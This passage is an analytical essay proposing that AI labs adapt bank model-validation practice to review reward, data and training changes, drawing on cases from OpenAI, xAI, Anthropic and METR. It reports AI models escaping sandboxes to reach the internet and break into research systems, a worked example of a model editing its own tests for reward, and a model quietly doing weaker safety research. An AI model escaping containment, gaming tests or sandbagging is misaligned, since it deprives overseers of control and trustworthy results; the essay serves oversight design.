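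Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If someone cuts the main signal's weight to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes flattery more likely. As with the points for renters on the credit card scorecard, the edit changes only a stored number.

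Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests and a small trial with real users. Experts also tried the model by hand. The automatic tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and staff changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

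The testers were competent and spoke up, but they had too little influence for effective challenge. The trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured users' approval and OpenAI had trained the model partly on that approval. It could hardly reveal that the training had gone too far. A bank makes a similar mistake when it tests a scorecard only on the accounts its developer chose.

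OpenAI said it would let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy. These remedies mostly affect the checks before release, and would not necessarily bring in a reviewer when a researcher first proposes a new reward signal.

### xAI's unauthorized prompt change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt, the text a company puts in front of each user's message, for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. This changed how xAI deployed the model but left its training and weights the same. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts.

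xAI said in a statement on X the next day that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated company policy. xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit had bypassed it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

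Like Two Sigma, xAI had a procedure that people could bypass. Protecting the prompt still left other ways for Grok's behavior to change. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI attributed to an update to code upstream of the bot that brought old instructions back into use.

A lab can detect and reverse a prompt change more easily than a change to a reward signal. Users notice the effect of a prompt change within hours, and staff can delete the offending sentence. If someone makes an unauthorized change to a reward signal, the effect may appear only weeks later, mixed with the effects of every other change in the run. The lab may then have to go back to older weights or train the model further.

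### What OpenAI's safety framework covered

OpenAI issued new rules for dangerous models ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic update. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The rules would not have stopped the update, because sycophancy is not one of these areas.

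OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns this review to a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from several parts of the company. The group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends release, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group is therefore in much the same position as a bank's validators when the chief risk officer can overrule them. OpenAI has not said how often its leadership has rejected the group's advice.

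The framework put few demands on training itself. A model rated "High" in one of the three areas needed adequate safeguards before OpenAI deployed it. Only a model rated "Critical" needed them during development too. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating to Astra, for the model's hacking ability. For more than 16 months, then, no model had triggered the requirement for safeguards during development.

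Other labs' policies share some of these features. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists commitments to test models during training as well as before and after deployment, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready. Tests during training can catch problems earlier, but they are tests of an unfinished model, and a reviewer cannot tell from them whether a change to the data or the reward was sound.

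### Reviews between research, staff use and release

In July 2026 an OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review tied to release would never have covered it. METR had argued in a January 2025 post that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are deployed.

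OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as reasons. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and test its safeguards. This is the clearest public case of a lab making a large run wait for evidence. It is unclear who had the authority to approve the run, or how much evidence would have been enough.

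On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account of its controls, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model, according to a summary in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

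During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust training to make a model safe. Frontier models train without internet access behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. Software monitors all the models' output and stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

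On 20 September an agent in training got around the barriers through a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. Control Room would have saved little time that day unless someone had given the order sooner, so the automatic stop probably matters more.

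Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to evade security restrictions and replays records of past coding jobs to see how the model behaves. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Outside organizations also test the most capable models.

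The safety monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026). On a run that would otherwise need $100 million of computing, that would be about $20 million more.

Containment and monitoring limit the damage a model can do while it trains, which is a different problem from the one bank validation addresses. If a researcher gives too much weight to users' ratings, the training run will still produce a model that flatters users, even if the sandbox works perfectly.

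OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes something closer to validation, in which labs would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organized arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. A safety case also needs a critical reader, because the people who write it usually want the run to go ahead.

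The table sets out what is public about each step, mostly from OpenAI, which has published the most detail.

| Step | What is documented | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code, data or rewards | OpenAI tests minor adjustments separately before combining them | Who reviews a change, and whether the reviewer can block it |
| Starting a large run | OpenAI made one run wait for results from smaller ones | Who decides, and what evidence is enough |
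| Training | Isolation from the internet, monitoring, a central stop | Whether anyone independent checks that the run used the approved data and settings |
| Moving to staff use | A safety review, with tests of behavior | How often reviewers have refused |
| Release | More tests, a system card, outside testing of the strongest models | How often leadership has overruled the advisory group |

A lab may well have good procedures that it doesn't publish. Large software companies routinely have a second engineer read each code change, and AI labs presumably do too. But code review can't show much about a new dataset or reward, because nobody can tell from the code what effects it will have.

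### Training errors that labs found late

Anthropic has disclosed two mistakes in training its models. The first appears in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Testers found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, such as requests to help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic traced part of the problem to a fine-tuning dataset that staff had accidentally left out, and considered the problem largely fixed by the time of release. Comparing the datasets used with those planned could have revealed the omission earlier, without testing the model.

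The second problem was harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read that text for signs of bad intentions. If good-looking reasoning raises a model's reward, the model may learn to write reassuring text without behaving any better, so Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning from influencing the reward. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to this reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already on the market.

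Ordinary tests of the finished model would not reliably reveal such an error, because it would probably make the model's reasoning look better than it is. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both mistakes. Other labs may have made similar mistakes without noticing or disclosing them, so the disclosures can't be used to rank labs by how careful they are.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

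In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). This access would fill much of the gap in the table.

For a review of Anthropic in October 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found more in OpenAI's system that October. The people who found these vulnerabilities tested the controls directly, as a validator does when rerunning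 a developer's tests.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

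Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Their daily work is similar, but METR has less power. A bank can't ask its examiner to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and its main sanction is to publish its findings.

SE Gyges makes this objection forcefully, and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but this doesn't address social ties. SE Gyges is right about authority, but the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all seems too strong given what METR published afterward.

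METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR would probably have left this out if it only wanted to please Anthropic. The review appeared almost four months after 15 July, too late to affect what Anthropic did with those models in the summer.

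METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them rested on the removed evidence, but readers can't check most of its reasons. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so in this respect the public learns more about Anthropic than about a typical bank.

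The work METR had listed by early November consisted mostly of reviews of risk reports, tests of models before release and attacks on monitoring systems. None of it was devoted to a lab's training pipeline. Six people who arrived in October could hardly have finished a study of a training pipeline in three weeks, so the lack of one is not yet much evidence about whether Anthropic will keep that part of the pledge.

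OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope matters because an assessor whom OpenAI asks to look at monitoring has no obvious right to ask why someone changed a reward.

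### The White House accord

The US government has so far asked for outside checks without providing its own examiners. On 29 September 2026, a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

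The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. A lab might hire a firm that is good at reviewing paperwork and then learn that the standards require someone who can read training code. The standards could also cover only security and release, which would give the auditors no particular reason to look at changes during training.

Without examiners to check compliance, the accord may have less effect than SR 11-7 did. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them and protect their independence.

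### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication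 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A lab has to protect its secrets, and a safety employee can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend only on OpenAI's motives. A researcher who isn't sure why the others were dismissed may decide it is safest to give an evaluator only the official answer.

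OpenAI gives its staff a formal way to raise problems. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This process covers incidents that have already happened, and it would not obviously protect a researcher who wants to warn METR about a training change that has not yet caused one. About five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, so many more OpenAI employees will have to know what they are allowed to say.

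## Applying bank validation to AI training

A bank's validators usually reviewed a finished model, which the bank then used for months or years. An AI lab that copied this arrangement exactly would review its models just before release, as most labs already do in some form. To cover the work that produces a model, a lab has to review each change to the training workflow, such as a new dataset, reward signal or setting, and each large run that combines such changes.

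| Bank mechanism | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Needs altering | A list of finished models omits the data and rewards that shaped them |
| Tiers | Needs altering | The money at stake is a poor guide to how a change will affect behavior |
| Independent reviewers who can stop a change | Carries over | Researchers want approval for much the same reasons as a bank's developers |
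| Control over parameters as well as code | Carries over, with a longer list | Rewards, data and tests matter as much as code |
| Temporary exceptions with deadlines | Needs altering | A run can do its damage within days |
| Matching live changes against approvals | Carries over | Training already runs from files that software can compare |
| Validation at fixed intervals | Fails | The lab may replace the model before the date arrives |

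### Listing and ranking changes

The main entry in a lab's inventory would be a training run, listed with its starting weights, datasets, reward signals, settings, owner and reviewer. Each reward signal would also need its own entry listing every run that uses it, because one faulty reward can affect several models, as happened at Anthropic. If the inventory is complete, staff who find a faulty reward can look up the affected runs in minutes.

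Software can compile much of this list. A bank might learn of a spreadsheet only if its owner reported it. A large training run, however, needs thousands of chips, and the system that allocates them can refuse any run that has no entry in the list. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on a method for the later stages of training language models, describes a plan for software to record identifiers for the code, settings, starting model and data before a run begins. The software would also record a "dirty flag", which warns that someone has edited the code without saving the edit to its version history. Small experiments on a few chips could still go unlisted.

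A bank could rank a model partly by the size of the loan portfolio it affected. A lab would have to rank a training change by whether it alters what the model is rewarded for, whether it affects the monitoring or the tests, and whether staff can undo it by restoring saved weights. A change to a reward would go in the top tier even if it replaced a single number, while a faster way of loading the same data would normally go in the bottom tier.

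Combinations of changes also need a tier, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed, and their effects can be hard to separate afterward. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes AI agents that improve a search-ranking system, reports that the platform's live trial bundled many changes, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of their own. A reviewer should therefore approve the whole bundle that goes into a run as well as each part.

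### Stopping, locking and matching changes

Of the features of bank validation, the power to stop a change needs the least alteration for AI training. A researcher whose reputation depends on a benchmark score has a reason to press for approval, as JPMorgan's traders did with their VaR model. The reviewer's pay shouldn't depend on the score or the release date, and a training run shouldn't start until the reviewer agrees. If an executive overrules the reviewer, the lab should record who did so and why. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes such a record for every consequential decision at a lab, including early ones about how to filter training environments. Under the proposal, the lab would write the record before anyone acts, since an objection logged afterward could not have changed the decision. The lab would keep objectors' names from the public so that junior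 employees could object without being punished.

Training changes a model's weights, so a lab can't lock them the way a bank locks a scorecard's points, but it can lock what determines how they change, including the reward formula, the numbers in it, the mix of data and the instructions for any AI system that grades answers. A lab that locked the code but left the reward's numbers in a file any researcher could edit would repeat Two Sigma's mistake. The tests need separate protection, since a researcher who controls both the reward and the test can make almost any change look good. *AutoRL* (2026) describes AI agents that adjust rewards and data while they train another model. The evaluation stays fixed, and only people can change the objectives.

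People also make changes during a training run. *Interactive Training 2* (2026) presents software that lets a person or an AI agent request such changes and logs each request and its outcome. The paper recommends approval gates and rollback policies for high-stakes use, because permissions and limits on values can't guarantee that a change is safe.

In training, a temporary exception should have a computing limit as well as an expiry date. A lab might let a run use 5% of its planned computing before the review is complete, provided that the model has no internet access, no employee uses it for other work, and the lab has saved the earlier weights. Software would pause the run automatically at that limit. Exceptions should never cover a change that weakens monitoring or containment, because the lab relies on both to make its other exceptions safe.

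Checking that a run matches what was approved is probably easier in a lab than in most banks. The system that starts a run can compare the hashes of the run's code, settings and data with the approved ones, block the run if any differ, and repeat the comparison every hour. But a match proves only that the lab is running what the reviewer approved.

Fixed review dates don't work for AI labs, so a lab has to start a review whenever it makes an important change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the bank regime implicitly assumed a validated model would behave stably between reviews. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual review would often examine a model the lab had already replaced.

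### One change to a reward signal

Suppose a lab is fine-tuning a model to write software. The model earns 1 point for a program that passes a set of tests and loses 2 points if a checker catches it editing those tests. The penalty also stops the model from correcting tests that are wrong, so a researcher wants to cut it to 0.5 points.

The researcher registers the change, giving the reason, the expected effect and the version to compare it with. *AutoRL* includes a similar step. Before approving a change, the system checks that it can measure the expected effect against an earlier reference. Control staff put the researcher's change in the top tier because it alters a reward.

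The reviewer first compares the average reward for honest work with the reward for editing the tests. On hard tasks, honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. Editing the tests always produces a pass, and the checker catches half of the edits. Under the old penalty of 2 points, editing earns 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 points on average, less than honest work. Under the new penalty of 0.5 points, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points, so training would push the model toward editing. The reviewer also notices that the old penalty is less safe than it looked, because if the model learned to hide its edits and the checker caught only 30% of them, editing would earn 0.4 points, as much as honest work.

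An engineer from another team then starts two short runs from the same saved weights and data, one for each penalty. Each uses 2% of the computing planned for the full run. Both models attempt 500 tasks that have no honest solution, so they can pass only by editing the tests, and 200 tasks that include a faulty test. With the old penalty, the model passes 5 of the impossible tasks and corrects 60 of the faulty tests. With the new penalty, it passes 60 and corrects 140. The researcher was right about the benefit, but the reviewer rejects the change because cheating has risen twelvefold.

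The researcher returns with another version, which keeps the penalty at 2 points but waives it if a second checker confirms that the test was wrong. In a new short run, the model passes 6 impossible tasks and corrects 130 faulty tests. A difference between 5 and 6 could easily be chance, so the reviewer approves this version. But a short run can't show everything the model will learn in a long one, so the approval requires staff to repeat the 500 tasks after every tenth of the full run. Software pauses the run if the model passes more than 15.

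The lab's launch system, which the researcher can't alter, installs the approved files and starts the run. An hour later, a program checks the hashes. Another program takes 1,000 of the model's recent attempts, recalculates their rewards on a separate machine with the approved code, and compares them with those recorded during the run. This can catch an error that the hash check misses, such as a run that reads the penalty from an old file outside the approved list. If 40 of the rewards differ, the run pauses until someone outside the research team finds out why.

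### How many reviewers a lab would need

A lab that makes 200 changes a week and puts 5% of them in the top tier has 10 to review closely. If each review takes two reviewer-days, the lab needs 4 full-time reviewers working five-day weeks. If each takes 20 reviewer-days, it needs 40. These figures are illustrative, since no lab seems to have published its own.

The review in the example might take two days if the lab already had the 500 impossible tasks and an easy way to start paired runs, but twenty days if the reviewer had to write the tasks first. A lab may therefore gain more from building shared tests than from hiring more reviewers.

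The other 190 changes would go through automatic checks, but someone has to make sure that researchers haven't put important changes in a low tier. If reviewers spend half a day on each of 10 changes chosen at random, the lab needs one more reviewer. Even 41 people would be far fewer than the 115 validators at RMA's average large bank, though suitable candidates are probably scarcer.

Computing power could be a tighter limit than staff. The two short runs in the example use 4% of the computing power of a full run, so ten comparisons a week would use 40% of a full run's computing power, even if the reviewer never asked for a repeat. The lab could test several changes together and separate them only if the combined result looked bad, but it might then miss two effects that cancel out.

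### Differences between labs and banks

Researchers at an AI lab experiment constantly, and most of their ideas fail, while banks put new models into use much less often. Requiring approval for every experiment would nearly stop research. Banks can avoid a smaller version of this problem by letting modelers freely change a research copy of a model. A lab could likewise require approval only when a change enters a large training run, or a run whose model can use powerful tools.

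Waiting for approval would still slow a lab's work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote Anthropic's figure that around 80% of the time in sessions with its Claude models is spent waiting for a person. A lab racing its rivals has a reason to remove such waits, including those that exist for safety.

There is also no settled theory of how a reward shapes a large model, so a reviewer can't judge conceptual soundness the way a validator judges a pricing formula. Banks have the same difficulty with machine-learned models. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing them with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs nevertheless validated generative AI by default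 before regulators withdrew SR 11-7.

Paired runs can make up for some of the missing theory, but their value depends on the tests that follow them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A reviewer can therefore trust paired runs much more for measuring test editing, which is easy to provoke and count, than for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims.

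Comparing forecasts with outcomes should work for common faults such as flattery, but it will mostly fail for rare catastrophes. If a change leads a model to do something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90). Banks could watch for late payments before loans defaulted, and a lab can watch for near misses, such as an agent's attempts to reach a blocked internet address. These warnings help only if someone understands them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

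A credit scorecard can't lend money while it is being developed, but an AI model can sometimes act on the outside world during training, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such a model is in use as soon as it can run a command, so banks' rule that validation should precede first use means reviewing the training run before it starts. Since nobody can fully predict what the model will learn, the lab also needs to contain it, which bank validation never had to do.

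Few people outside the labs can judge a change to a reward. Employees from other teams can do the daily review, so this shortage matters more for checking whether that review is honest. Money for outside evaluation is arriving quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But experienced reviewers take years to train, and Accenture, a consulting firm, also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to antagonize a leading lab.

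Banks followed SR 11-7 largely because of their examiners, and AI training has no established supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision also began as an agreement among banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its members when rumors spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because a lab can train a model without its rivals' cooperation, whereas a bank needed the clearing house to settle payments with other banks.

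### AI systems as reviewers

A lab that needs 40 reviewers will be tempted to use AI systems, and labs already use them for related work. According to figures compiled by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. On the company's most-used internal platform, the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people read roughly one record in every one or two million. The monitors look for bad behavior by agents and don't review training changes, but the volume of material creates the same pressure to use AI for both tasks.

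A lab can easily give an AI reviewer influence by having the launch system block any run the reviewer rejects. Competence and incentives are harder to ensure. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. A lab can't assume that such a model would review a safety measure as carefully as a change that improves performance. Risk.net's *Bot's job?* reports that some bank quants also doubt that AI can validate a bank's models.

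Adding a second AI reviewer may achieve little if it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 of every 100 flawed changes. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 1 of the 100. But if 8 of the 10 have flaws that neither can detect, perhaps because both were trained on similar data, both will miss at least those 8, and more copies of the same reviewer won't catch them.

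An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the change. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code recently merged into Anthropic's codebase, so a Claude reviewer would mostly be checking Claude's work. A lab could use another company's model, or show the reviewer the results of a paired run without the author's explanation. Agreement among AI systems is not enough by itself. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, several language models had to agree on which ideas to try and which changes to keep, but the researchers still considered a code audit essential because some bugs had improved the score.

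A lab can plant flaws to measure how many its reviewers miss. Pistillo and colleagues compare this to US airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Their organization, Apollo Research, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read what the automatic reviewers flag. A lab could plant 50 faulty reward changes a year among the real ones and, before the run starts, cancel any that a reviewer approves. Some should be faults that ordinary scripts miss, because Ahmadi Achachlouei showed that an AI reviewer can otherwise get credit just by repeating the scripts' results. Even then, the test would probably overstate the detection rate, since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

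People can also approve an AI system's proposals without thinking. Pistillo and colleagues want each lab to list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large run, and to count how many deliberately flawed proposals those people reject. For changes to training, a lab could let an AI reviewer reject any change and approve those in the lower tiers, but require a person to approve each top-tier change, because a wrong approval can do far more harm than a wrong rejection, which usually delays work by a few days. In the staffing example, this would leave people with ten approvals a week.

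### Proposals for labs and their critics

Most published proposals are more about how a lab should organize oversight than about how a reviewer should examine a particular change. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) described how AI companies could divide work among owners, control staff and auditors, as banks do. Research and product managers would take the place of a bank's model owners.

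Schuett found no high-quality study showing that this arrangement reduces risk, although 75% of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal auditors said their organizations used it. There was some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though their perceptions may have been wrong. Critics cited by Schuett object that control staff are often too close to the people making the profits and lack the skill to challenge them. They also warn that sharing responsibility among several groups can create a false sense of security. JPMorgan's review of its VaR model showed all these faults. Schuett replied that much depends on how a company implements the arrangement. That is probably true, but it makes the arrangement hard to test, because its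 defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

Schuett observed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that labs did not seem to have anyone responsible for judging whether their risk management worked, though they might have kept such a role private. Gomez and colleagues set out how a lab could create one. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest and delay releases most. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 breach, yet left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

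Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the lab who can call on outside specialists. Even the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, which is too long to wait before approving a reward change. An auditor could use that time to check finished runs, for example by picking 30 and tracing each one back to its approval.

Other proposals rely on outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares a lab's system cards to a company's financial statements and its safety measures to internal controls, and proposes that independent auditors assess both. It also warns that auditors who depend on a few large clients may be too lenient with them, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. The danger may be greater in AI, since only a few companies train frontier models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows buffers and early warnings from the bank rules that followed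 the 2008 crisis. These might help with risks that build up at several labs at once, but not with reviewing a single change.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want outsiders to have more power. They argue that bank supervision works because the bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay, everyone knows the steps from a question to an order, and the supervisor can act. In their view, Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators leaves out all three. They propose a fund that all participating labs pay into, and contracts that let a supervisor halt specified actions, such as starting a run above a stated amount of computing. Labs would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two could show that a lab was starting new models before dealing with problems in the last ones, though Rosenbacke and colleagues expect labs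 to manipulate both figures.

SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A contract would partly answer this objection by binding Anthropic for a fixed term, though Anthropic could refuse to renew it. Supervisors may also fail to use their powers. The New York Fed had independent funding and could escalate its concerns, yet it never carried out its planned examinations of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite the Swiss regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.
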